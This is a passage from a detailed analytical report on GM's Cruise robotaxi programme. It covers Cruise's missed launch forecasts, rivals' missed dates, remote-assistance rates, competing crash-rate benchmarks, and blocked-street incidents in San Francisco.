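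Counting crashes of every kind gives an answer even sooner, and Cruise already had a record of them. Its cars had 22 collisions in 2017, according to CDRinfo, or roughly one for every 6,000 miles they drove in California. Human drivers have one reported crash about every 526,000 miles. The gap overstates the danger, because companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers never would, and in some of Cruise's crashes another driver rear-ended a car that was driving hesitantly. But passengers and other road users would have suffered those collisions too.

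Data on injuries and minor crashes isn't enough to determine how many people a fleet would kill, because a cautious car may have few everyday accidents but still have a rare fault that makes it drive into something at full speed.

Engineers can use simulation to repeat a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes, and to check that a fix works before it reaches the road. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) listed every contact during driverless operation over 6.1 million miles, and added the collisions that simulation predicted would have happened if safety drivers had not intervened. Simulation can show how software behaves in situations that engineers have met or imagined. But it is only as reliable as its model of other road users, who might have braked or swerved differently, and it can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of.

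A safety case can combine all this evidence in one argument. For example, engineers might use track tests to show that the backup brakes work, simulation to show how the car responds to cyclists, and road data to check both. A reviewer can look for flaws in the argument without waiting for deaths to reveal them. A safety case can justify a limited first service, but it can't replace the missing miles of road data. Its conclusion also depends on whether the company has listed the right hazards.

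Kalra and Paddock thought that no method would remove all uncertainty, and suggested pilot studies before widespread use. A small driverless service produces evidence that tests with a safety driver cannot. It also exposes passengers and others on the street to some risk, which is a good reason to start with few cars, low speeds and quiet hours. GM had promised investors large fleets in the most complex environments, which left little room for a small pilot.

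### Ammann's reasons for waiting

Ammann wrote that Cruise would greatly increase its "testing and validation miles" during the rest of 2019, which delayed driverless deployment past the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). He told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that Cruise could not validate the cars' performance and safety in time. Cruise would launch only when it could demonstrate a net benefit to road safety, and "move fast and break things" had no place in such work.

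Cruise had good reasons to postpone the launch. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and another death could have turned the public and regulators against the whole industry. Axios' *GM's Cruise* (2019) treated the postponement as evidence that Barra was keeping a promise to deploy only cars that GM could prove were safer than human drivers. Cruise chose to miss the deadline rather than meet it in name only by charging a few passengers for suburban rides with safety drivers aboard, much as Waymo was doing near Phoenix.

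But Ammann's explanation makes the original date look worse. The need for validation he described already existed in November 2017, and Kalra and Paddock had already published calculations of how many miles it would take. Extra miles in the second half of 2019 could help Cruise find faults, but they could not come close to proving that the cars would kill fewer people. Cruise also still had to improve the system, not just validate it. If its cars were really going to crash at least nine times as often as human drivers, more evidence would have confirmed that they should stay off the road.

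Cruise also did not become much more careful about forecasts. Ammann said there was "a clear line of sight" to regulatory approval and a rollout in San Francisco, but Cruise did not collect its first fare for a driverless ride until almost three years later. GM's shares fell by no more than 0.6% in early trading after the announcement, perhaps because Reuters had reported nine months earlier that a large launch in 2019 looked very unlikely.

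### What went wrong with the extrapolation

In 2017 Ammann said the launch date depended on Cruise keeping up its "current rate of change". He did not name a measure, but the disengagement reports are the only public data series that can show whether Cruise did so. Its miles per disengagement rose 23-fold in the year to November 2017. Two more years at that rate would have brought the figure to about 670,000 by November 2019. It reached only 12,221, because it rose about fourfold in the year to November 2018 and a little over twofold in the year after.

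Progress slowed partly because the remaining faults were rare. Sacha Arnoud, a director of engineering at Waymo, said that "when you're 90% done you still have 90% to go". At 37,000 miles a month, Cruise would have met a fault that causes trouble once in 100,000 miles about once every three months. After a repair, it would have needed about 300,000 miles without a repeat, or eight months of driving, to be 95% confident that the fault had become any rarer. Simulation can shorten the wait, but only after somebody has noticed the fault. In all its Californian driving in the year to November 2017, Cruise had only about a 12% chance of meeting a given problem that occurs once in a million miles.

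Cruise also moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, replaced its cars with new generations and gave its safety drivers new instructions. Each change was sensible but made it harder to compare one year's numbers with the next. When Cruise missed its mileage target, it argued that learning per mile mattered more, but outsiders had no way to check how much it was learning.

Demonstrations also gave investors little evidence of whether the cars were ready. Before journalists rode in its cars in the autumn of 2017, Cruise trimmed at least one bush so that the cars would not mistake it for a moving object and swerve, a person briefed on the matter told The Information. In a January 2020 post quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt wrote that companies "carefully curate demo routes" and avoid cyclists and pedestrians. He argued that even thousands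 of such trips without anyone touching the wheel would not show that a car was ready.

The arithmetic supports him. At Cruise's 2019 rate, a visitor could expect to take about 2,400 five-mile rides before a disengagement, so a demonstration would probably be flawless. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would have had about 16 disengagements a day, with nobody in the car to deal with them. At one near-collision every 450 miles, the same fleet would have had more than 400 near-collisions a day.

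Business Insider reported that the computers in Cruise's cars occasionally shut down completely, once while Honda's chief executive, Takahiro Hachigo, was riding in one. Without a driver to steer to the kerb, only the backup systems could have brought the car to a safe stop.

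## Did rival companies meet their own dates?

GM's miss was typical. Seven rival programmes named a year for driverless cars, and all missed it, by 20 months to more than five years. Three of them never delivered what they had promised. An eighth company, WeRide, has until 31 December 2026 to deliver the service it promised in Madrid.

In the table, each delay runs from December of the promised year to the month the company first charged for a driverless ride. By this measure, Cruise was 30 months late.

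| Programme | Promised year | First driverless public rides | First driverless fares | Delay | Fleet in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise (GM) | 2019 | February 2022 | June 2022 | 30 months | None |
| Ford and Argo AI | 2021 | Never | Never | No launch | None |
| Uber's own cars | 2019 | Never | Never | No launch | None |
| Tesla | 2020 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 61 months | Not stated |
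| Zoox (Amazon) | 2020 | September 2025 | August 2026 | 68 months | Not stated |
| Motional (Hyundai) | 2023 | December 2026 | December 2026 | 36 months | A handful |
| Baidu Apollo Go | 2020 | August 2022 | August 2022 | 20 months | Not stated |
| Pony.ai, in California | 2022 | Never | Never | No launch | 2,768, none of them in California |
| WeRide, in Madrid | 2026 | Pending | Pending | Pending | More than 2,300 worldwide |

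### Ford and Uber

In August 2016 Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, said that Ford would have a high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. Ford chose a developer for the software six months later, when it agreed to invest $1 billion over five years in Argo AI, a new start-up in Pittsburgh. In April 2019 Fields's successor, Jim Hackett, admitted that Ford had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", and a year later Ford moved the launch to 2022, citing the pandemic.

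Argo's Fords began carrying Lyft passengers in Miami Beach in December 2021, with safety drivers aboard. In May 2022 Argo started running cars without drivers in Miami and Austin, with its own staff as passengers. Ford and Volkswagen, which had invested in 2019, stopped funding Argo in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its effort to driver assistance for private cars. Jim Farley, who had replaced Hackett, said that profitable driverless fleets were a long way off and that Ford did not have to create the technology itself. Argo had begun its driverless runs only five months earlier, so Ford's decision is stronger evidence about the expected return than about whether the cars could drive themselves.

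Uber planned to write its own software and buy the cars. On 20 November 2017, ten days before GM's investor event, Volvo agreed to supply Uber with up to 24,000 XC90s between 2019 and 2021. Because this was a maximum, outsiders could infer how big Uber hoped to become but very little about when. In January 2018, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that self-driving Ubers would be in real use within about 18 months.

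On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also cut its test crews from two people to one, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

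Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles between interventions. Khosrowshahi had made his forecast two months earlier, and his engineers must have known roughly that figure. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. In December 2020 it agreed to hand the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The deal valued the unit at about $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before.

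### Tesla

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla planned to turn cars its customers already owned into robotaxis with a software update, so the date depended almost entirely on the software. Owners could then rent out their cars through an app. The cars relied mainly on cameras and had no lidar, which kept them cheap enough to sell to the public.

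Little public evidence supported Tesla's date. The company reported 12.2 miles of autonomous testing in California in all of 2019, while Cruise drove hundreds of thousands. California did not count customers' driving with Tesla's assistance features as autonomous testing. Tesla could argue that it learned from this driving, but the customers were supervising the cars, so their miles could not show how the software would perform on its own.

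Regulation is a poor explanation for the delay, though Musk also warned that regulators would not approve the cars everywhere. Texas had allowed driverless cars without a special permit since 2017, but Tesla did not start there until June 2025. It began in Austin with about a dozen cars, which carried invited passengers and an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Musk announced the first rides without this monitor in January 2026. Tesla appears to have taken until August to remove monitors from the rest of the Austin fleet, based on tracking data described in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

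By November Tesla was running cars with no employee aboard in seven cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. The list comes from IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese report on the Fort Worth launch. It does not include the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla has carried passengers since July 2025 in a service that launched with an employee in the driver's seat.

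Tesla's driverless mileage had passed one million by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Waymo is about 200 million miles ahead. Tesla's total was still below the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires to show that a fleet crashes no more often than people do, and it provides almost no evidence about the rate of deaths.

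Tesla remains far from the million robotaxis Musk predicted for 2020. The federal audit of the Cybercab, its car without a fixed steering wheel, covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Tesla now says private buyers may receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objects that the owners would have no way to use them.

### Zoox and Motional

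Zoox chose the slowest route, designing a vehicle from scratch along with the software. In 2018 its founders promised a driverless ride-hailing service by 2020. Amazon bought the company in 2020, reportedly for more than $1 billion, and Zoox did not show its vehicle to the public until December of that year.

Zoox opened free driverless rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. It later did the same in parts of San Francisco, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox could not charge for rides until NHTSA granted its commercial exemption in July 2026, according to Popa's *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (2026). Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reported that paid rides in Las Vegas were due to begin the week after 5 August.

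The unusual vehicle delayed Zoox's move from free rides to fares by about 11 months, roughly a sixth of its total delay. It probably also added to the delay indirectly, since Zoox had to engineer and test a whole vehicle while others bought theirs. By September Zoox was also serving the Las Vegas airport, its first airport service (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*).

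Motional began in 2020 as a joint venture between Hyundai and Aptiv, a car-parts supplier. That December, Motional and Lyft announced that driverless rides would start in several American cities in 2023. Motional's cars were also available on Uber's app in Las Vegas from 2022, but they carried safety monitors, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026).

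Aptiv decided in early 2024 to stop funding Motional. Hyundai spent almost $1 billion on new capital for the company and part of Aptiv's stake. Motional cut about 40% of its staff, suspended its public rides and reset its driverless launch for 2026. Nam (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* that it met the new date with four weeks to spare, on 2 December.

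Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* describes a small launch, with a handful of electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s serving the Strip, downtown and some shopping districts. Passengers book through Uber at the normal fare and can ask for a human driver instead. The cars do not yet go to the airport, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026), which adds that Zoox had joined Uber's app in the same city a month earlier. Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, now expects the group to catch up with the leaders in two years, but nobody will be able to check that forecast unless Hyundai says what it means by catching up.

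### Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide

When the search company Baidu launched its Apollo driving project in April 2017, it aimed to have fully autonomous driving on highways and open city roads by 2020. In August 2022 it received permits to charge for rides with no staff aboard in Wuhan and Chongqing, starting with five cars in each city. The 20-month delay is the shortest in the table but also the least certain, because Baidu's 2020 target was for the technology and it had given no date for opening a paid taxi service.

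Baidu missed its later expansion target by much more. In November 2021 it said that Apollo Go, its robotaxi service, would reach 65 cities by 2025. China Daily reported in October 2025 that it had reached 22. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's results, gives a total of 30 a year later. Even that total appears to include places such as London and Hong Kong, where the cars were still being tested.

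Baidu looks much stronger when measured by rides. Its Apollo Go service provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about 34,000 a day. In the same quarter of 2026, its cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) autonomously. Baidu evidently found it easier to add cars and passengers in cities where it already operated than to expand to new ones.

Pony.ai began a pilot in Guangzhou in 2018. In 2021 it said it would open a driverless service in California the following year. That October one of its driverless test cars hit a road divider in Fremont, and the California DMV suspended Pony's driverless permit. In 2022 the DMV also revoked its permit to test with safety drivers, because Pony had failed to monitor their driving records. Pony built its business in China instead.

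Pony has done much better on its recent promises. In November 2025 it planned to triple its fleet to 3,000 robotaxis in 2026, according to Caixin's *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026* (2025). It had 1,975 at the end of June, according to *Pony.ai Reports Record Growth in Paid Robotaxi Services*, and 2,768 three months later. It has raised its goal for the year to 3,500, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It added 793 cars in the third quarter and needs 732 more in the fourth, so the higher target is within reach.

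Those results also contain some evidence on safety. Pony pays about 40% as much to insure one of its newest robotaxis as it would for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, so their prices are more persuasive than a company's claims about its own cars. But the comparison comes from Pony and covers Chinese policies and roads.

WeRide, another developer from Guangzhou, had more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October, about 600 of them in the Middle East, according to WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It also operates in Singapore and Switzerland. Robotaxis brought in just over 100 million yuan ($15 million) in the third quarter. More than 90% of that came from abroad, although WeRide's cars in China average 21 trips a day.

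WeRide's deadline for Madrid looks tight. Monika (2026), in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*, reported in October that WeRide and Uber planned to open Spain's first commercial robotaxi service by the end of the year. They received a Spanish licence in September, but WeRide described it in its results as permission to test, after which it could start mapping the area. They could perhaps still meet the date with safety drivers aboard, since a commercial launch need not be driverless.

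### How bad was Cruise's delay?

Cruise was late, but only Baidu had a shorter delay. Among the eight programmes whose deadlines have passed, the median delay is between Tesla's 61 months and Zoox's 68, if the three that never launched as promised are counted as the longest delays. Cruise's delay was less than half the median.

A company that gives itself two years can miss by less than one that gives itself five, so it also helps to compare the time each company took with the time it had allowed:

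- Baidu took about 1.5 times as long as it had allowed.
- Motional took twice as long.
- Cruise took 2.2 times as long, 55 months instead of 25.
- Zoox took 3.3 times as long.
- Tesla took four times as long.

Cruise again ranks in the better half. But both measures count the delay only until the first driverless fare, which favors companies that had promised large fleets. GM told investors it would deploy at scale, but three months after its first fare Cruise had at most 70 driverless cars running at once. Tesla promised a million robotaxis. Neither delay has an end date if it is measured to the delivery of the promised fleet.

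The comparison also depends on which promise is counted. Motional made its forecast in December 2020, after Cruise, Ford and Uber had missed or moved theirs, so it could learn from them. One of the businesses that became Motional was nuTonomy, a start-up that in 2016 aimed to launch a driverless taxi service in Singapore in 2018. Counting from 2018 would turn Motional's 36 months into eight years.

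The list is also biased because it includes only companies that announced a date, and those were often raising money or reassuring shareholders. It omits cautious developers that promised nothing, which makes delays look more common than they were. It also omits obscure start-ups that made promises and then ran out of money, which has the opposite effect. The table can show that announced dates were unreliable, but not how long a robotaxi takes to develop on average. Waymo, for example, is not in the table, but it opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, before any of the companies listed.

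Companies kept several of their promises. Cruise tested without a driver by the end of 2020, Motional launched in 2026, and Pony is adding cars on schedule. Cruise set its date about two months ahead. Pony set its date about a year ahead and was expanding something that already worked. Motional set its second date more than two years ahead, but it had already spent years running the same service with a person aboard. Most of the failed promises came from companies that had not yet driven on public roads with an empty driver's seat, and so had little basis for estimating how long it would take.

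### Which kinds of company survived?

Three carmakers backed robotaxi subsidiaries. Ford and GM closed theirs, while Hyundai kept Motional going and put more money into it in the same year that Motional's other parent company withdrew. Hyundai also has factories to run and shareholders who expect a profit every quarter, so those pressures alone don't explain why Ford and GM gave up.

Technology companies that put their systems into another firm's car also have a mixed record. Uber failed with Volvo's XC90, but Pony and WeRide survived with cars from partners. This approach is practical because a car with ordinary controls needs no federal exemption in the United States and the carmaker has already tested its brakes and crash protection. However, it does not make the software safer, and software was Uber's problem.

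Zoox has survived with a purpose-built vehicle and Tesla with camera-based cars, but each is a single case. Amazon could afford to fund Zoox through about six years without fares, and Tesla had a business selling cars to private drivers. Tesla's long delay may mean that driverless operation is harder to reach with cameras alone, or equally that Musk's forecast was the least realistic of the group, and one company's dates aren't enough to tell which.

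Robotaxi companies now commonly partner with ride-hailing apps. In 2017, GM told investors that its great advantage was owning the car, the software and the service. Even Zoox, which owns all three, is now on Uber's app. Abroad, WeRide supplies the technology and remote support, while local partners pay for the cars and run the fleet. Pony's partners buy the vehicles and pay it a licence fee for as long as the vehicles run, and they have committed to more than 4,000, according to 杨 (2026) in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*.

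This arrangement lets an unprofitable company expand without buying every car itself, which Cruise could not do. But the developer has to share the fares, and part of its growth comes from one-off vehicle sales that will stop if partners do not reorder. 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) raises this last risk about Pony. Working with a ride-hailing app also does not guarantee that a developer will survive, since Argo was working with Lyft when Ford closed it.

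Money explains survival better than structure does. Pony is the clearest example, because it had no wealthy parent company. In 2022 its chief executive, James Peng, told all staff that the first goal was to stay alive. Its robotaxi revenue then fell from $9.0 million in 2022 to $7.3 million in 2024, but revenue from self-driving trucks rose from $22.4 million to $40.4 million, which helped keep the company going. The early launch dates matter here because a company that expects to launch in two years plans its funding for two years, and most of these companies needed at least twice as long.

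The surviving companies are still spending heavily. WeRide's research costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 1.45 times its revenue, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). WeRide and Pony both say that their cars in Guangzhou now earn more than they cost to run, but that excludes head-office research and the cost of expanding to new cities. Both companies were still losing money overall.

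## How large and how safe was the service of 2022 and 2023?

Cruise carried paying passengers in driverless cars for 16 months, from June 2022 to October 2023. Its driverless fleet peaked at about 400 cars across several cities. Until August 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, its main market, only at night and in part of the city.

### A paid service inside a larger free one

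Cruise needed a new approval from the California Public Utilities Commission whenever it wanted to enlarge the area or hours of its paid service. It could expand its free service without waiting for that approval, and did so quickly. Cruise (2022), an application in December of that year to extend the paid service, lists the steps up to that point:

| Date | Passengers | Area and hours | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
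| June 2022 | The public | Part of San Francisco, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Yes |
| August 2022 | Staff and selected members of the public | Nearly 70% of the city, 9 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. | No |
| Early November 2022 | Staff and selected members of the public | Nearly all of the city, 9 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. | No |
| Mid-November 2022 | Staff | Daytime, 5:30 a.m. to 9 p.m. | No |
| December 2022 | University of San Francisco students | Nearly all of the city, 9 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. | No |
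| August 2023 | The public | The whole city at all hours | Yes |

By mid-December 2022, Cruise had given more than 10,000 driverless rides under its permit and charged for more than 4,000 of them, or about 20 paid rides a night over the paid service's first six months. WeRide's robotaxis in China now average 21 trips a day each, about as many as Cruise's entire paid service provided then.

Most of Cruise's driving was still testing with a safety driver. Of the nearly five million miles reported in the application, a little over 600,000 were driverless. The driverless total reached one million in February 2023 and passed three million by August, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*. From February to August, Cruise therefore added more than 300,000 driverless miles a month, about five times its average over the first 15 months.

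### From 70 cars to 390

In September 2022 Cruise had about 100 robotaxis in San Francisco, had run at most 70 of them at once, and talked about having 5,000 there. Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to*, a Fortune investigation based partly on interviews with 11 former Cruise workers, also reports that 70 were on the city's roads at the end of the year.

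Vogt told investors on 25 July 2023 that Cruise had 390 cars, and in early August it was running 300 in San Francisco at night and 100 by day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). The night fleet was 6% of the 5,000 Cruise had spoken of. Cruise's total fleet had almost quadrupled in ten months, from a base of 100 cars. That was faster than the yearly tripling it needed to reach a million vehicles by 2030, though such growth would have been much harder from a base of 100,000.

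In September 2022 Cruise said it would enter Phoenix and Austin within about three months, and it began driverless rides in both that December, so another of its short-range forecasts proved correct. By October 2023 it was also operating in Houston, Dallas and Miami. The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 400 driverless cars when it stopped the service, half of them in San Francisco, which leaves an average of about 40 for each of the other five cities. A recall in November 2023 covered 950 cars with Cruise's driving system, so more than half of them were not in the driverless fleet.

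Former employees disagree about whether the cars were ready for this growth. One told Mathews that "these vehicles were not ready", and described cars that froze in the middle of junctions and could not detect objects close to the ground. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, with billions of simulated miles, and that it shrank or stopped the fleet that year over even small problems.

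The two accounts may describe different periods. Several people said Vogt became focused on scale in 2023, and one recalled an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of that year. At $2.50 a mile and a generous 60,000 paid miles per car a year, Cruise would have needed 1,000 cars to reach that goal.

### How often people helped the cars

Cruise's remote assistance staff worked in Scottsdale, Arizona, in a control room open day and night. Each agent sat in a cubicle with three screens and worked four ten-hour shifts a week. Besides advising driverless cars, the agents watched the safety drivers in test cars and alerted a supervisor if a driver let go of the wheel or began to blink slowly.

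In November 2023, after Cruise had grounded its fleet, The New York Times reported that workers intervened to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Many readers concluded that the cars weren't really driving themselves. Vogt replied on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces his reply and the further details Cruise gave CNBC.

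Vogt said the mileage figure measured how often a car opened a remote session. Cars often opened one before they were certain they needed help, and many resolved the problem before anyone looked. Other sessions were quick requests for permission to proceed. The cars received remote assistance for 2% to 4% of their driving time. Cruise said that a session occurred every four to five miles, that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, and that it had one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Gizmodo pointed out that Vogt had largely confirmed the newspaper's account.

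Cruise's numbers are consistent with each other. At 12 miles an hour, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to cover the four to five miles between help sessions. If it is getting help for 2% to 4% of that time, each session lasts between 24 seconds and a minute. An agent with 15 to 20 cars would be busy for 30% to 80% of a shift, which leaves some room for times when several cars need help at once. Vogt said Cruise had deliberately overstaffed for such bursts and would need fewer agents per car in a larger fleet.

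The cars had to avoid collisions without the agents' help, because a car at 25 miles an hour travels 110 feet in three seconds. Most sessions involved no danger, so the rate of one every four or five miles is not comparable with the 12,221 miles between disengagements that Cruise reported for 2019. But the large gap between the two figures means that the disengagement reports had given the public little idea of how much help a commercial fleet would need.

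Remote assistance was affordable at this level. With 15 to 20 cars per agent, and agents paid a taxi driver's wages, it would cost 7 to 9 cents a mile. The total of 1.5 workers per car was a bigger problem. Vogt said this figure included the people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars, and that it would also improve with scale. A taxi that runs around the clock needs about four full-time drivers, so Cruise had reduced the labour for a car in constant use. But in San Francisco, two thirds of the cars it ran at night were off the road by day.

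Cruise's cars also depended on a working data connection. On 11 August 2023, ten of them stopped on three streets in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed limited bandwidth caused by a music festival more than four miles away. A fault in a shared network can strand many robotaxis at once, whereas a confused human driver blocks only one street.

### Cruise's human benchmark

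The national figure of about one reported crash every 515,000 miles is a poor benchmark for a city taxi, because it omits most minor crashes and covers every kind of road. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), explains that national data record where crashes happen but not how far people drive on each type of road. Researchers therefore cannot use these data to calculate a crash rate for city ride-hail driving.

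Cruise and GM supported a study to fill this gap. Researchers from the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech recorded ride-hail driving in San Francisco from 2016 to 2018, excluding some roads with speed limits above 35 miles an hour. The Michigan fleet had 1,149 cars owned by GM's Maven brand. Virginia Tech used more precise instruments to follow 89 cars. Some cars were in both fleets, so the researchers could check how many crashes each method missed.

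Over 5.6 million miles, the study estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,414 miles. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* discloses that Cruise built the statistical model combining the two data sets and added two further benchmarks. Cruise assumed that the ride-hail driver was mainly responsible for half of the crashes and classed crashes above a 5-mile-an-hour threshold as carrying a "meaningful risk of injury".

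In April 2023, Cruise published a record of its first million driverless miles, nearly all in San Francisco (Cruise, 2023). The cars had 36 collisions, one with a reported injury. Cruise first claimed 54% fewer collisions than human drivers, based on a rough version of the human benchmark. It raised this to 65% when the full study came out, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The counts for Cruise below are calculated from its percentages.

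| Type of collision | Human drivers, per million miles | Cruise's claim | Implied count for Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 65% fewer | About 23 |
| Driver or car mainly responsible | 32.45 | 94% fewer | About 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% fewer | About 3 |

Cruise evidently left about 13 of its 36 collisions out of the comparison. It had a reason to exclude some, because its sensors could detect the tap of a hand, which the instruments in the human study would have missed. But Cruise decided which collisions to exclude, and with all 36 included, the reduction falls from 65% to 45%.

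The human rate also includes an estimate of crashes that nobody recorded. A rate of 64.9 per million implies about 364 crashes in the study, but the two fleets recorded at most 217, so at least 40% come from the model. Correcting for missed crashes is sensible, but the result then depends heavily on the correction.

The injury claim looks stronger. If Cruise's cars had been as dangerous as the human drivers in the study, they would have had only about a 0.3% chance of three or fewer such collisions in a million miles. However, the human study put every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist in the more serious categories. Pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles came into contact with Cruise's cars five times, so Cruise must have left out at least some of these. The omission is defensible because the cars were stationary each time and nobody reported an injury. Counting all five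 would reduce the improvement to at most 57%.

### An independent count

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Jiayu Joyce Chen and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, used official records instead. It compared robotaxis with Uber's human drivers in San Francisco, and its result was much less favorable to Cruise. The work had funding from the California DMV, which regulated Cruise.

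| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Ride-hail drivers, Michigan fleet | 5.4 million | 196 | 36.2 |
| Ride-hail drivers, Virginia Tech fleet | 416,000 | 21 | 50.5 |
| Self-driving cars with safety drivers, several companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
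| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

On these figures, Cruise crashed about four times as often as Uber's drivers, but a little less often than the human drivers in its own benchmark, whose rate was 64.9. Much of the disagreement about Cruise's safety is therefore about how often human drivers crash.

Chen and Shladover argue that Cruise's benchmark may be too high. The model may have counted some crashes twice when the records from the two fleets did not quite match. The researchers had a "high confidence" crash rate for a small part of San Francisco, but used a higher rate for the whole city. Ride-hail drivers are also more likely than other drivers to be young and male, and they work long hours, all of which raises their crash risk.

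Uber's figure is probably too low, because its drivers may not report the minor scrapes that Cruise had to report. Instruments in the Michigan fleet recorded more than twice Uber's crash rate among the same kind of drivers in the same city. Uber's data also come from 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic for months. On the other hand, Cruise drove mostly at night, when fewer people were on the streets, while Uber's drivers worked at all hours.

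Cruise's rate in the table may also be too high. Chen and Shladover took all 44 driverless crashes from federal and state records, but they took the mileage from Cruise's reports on its two passenger programmes, which total only 727,000 miles. Cruise had already driven a million driverless miles by February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco. If the 44 crashes happened over a million miles, the rate would be 44 per million. If they happened over three million, it would be about 15, about the same as Uber's. The right figure is probably between these, so the comparison is weak evidence that Cruise was worse than human drivers, but it does undermine the claim that Cruise had proved itself better.

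Comparing fault for the crashes is no easier. Cruise judged its own cars mainly responsible for about two collisions in a million miles, but it assumed that human drivers were to blame for half of their collisions. In Uber's records, the Uber driver was mainly at fault in only 23% of crashes. Using that share instead of half would lower Cruise's claimed improvement from 94% to about 87%, which is still large.

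These data could not show how often Cruise's cars would seriously hurt someone. Cruise needed 3.9 million miles without an injury to show, by Kalra and Paddock's method, that it was no worse than average drivers, but it had an injury in its first million. That one injury doesn't show that the cars were dangerous either, since an average driver would have about a 54% chance of at least one injury over the same distance. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, told legislators in July 2023 that the industry needed at least 100 million more miles to support claims about fatalities. Waymo says it had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

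### Blocked streets, trams and fire hoses

San Francisco's complaints were mostly about cars that stopped in the wrong place, which crash statistics don't measure. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, 911 callers reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. By August 2023 the public and city staff had reported more than 600 incidents in which Cruise's or Waymo's cars interfered with the street, according to San Francisco (2023), a legal motion by the city's transport and planning agencies.

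Some of the incidents in the motion put people at risk or held up large numbers of them:

- In September 2022 a Cruise car failed to give way to a light rail train with about 140 people aboard. It blocked the train for seven minutes, and the passengers had to get off.
- In May and June 2023, Cruise cars drove into two roadwork sites and stopped only when a worker stepped in front of them. One car left, circled the block and returned twice.
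- In July a Cruise car entered the scene of an active fire, and it took 30 minutes to direct it out remotely.
- On at least two occasions, Cruise cars ran over fire hoses. This can burst a hose full of water or drag an empty one and knock firefighters over.

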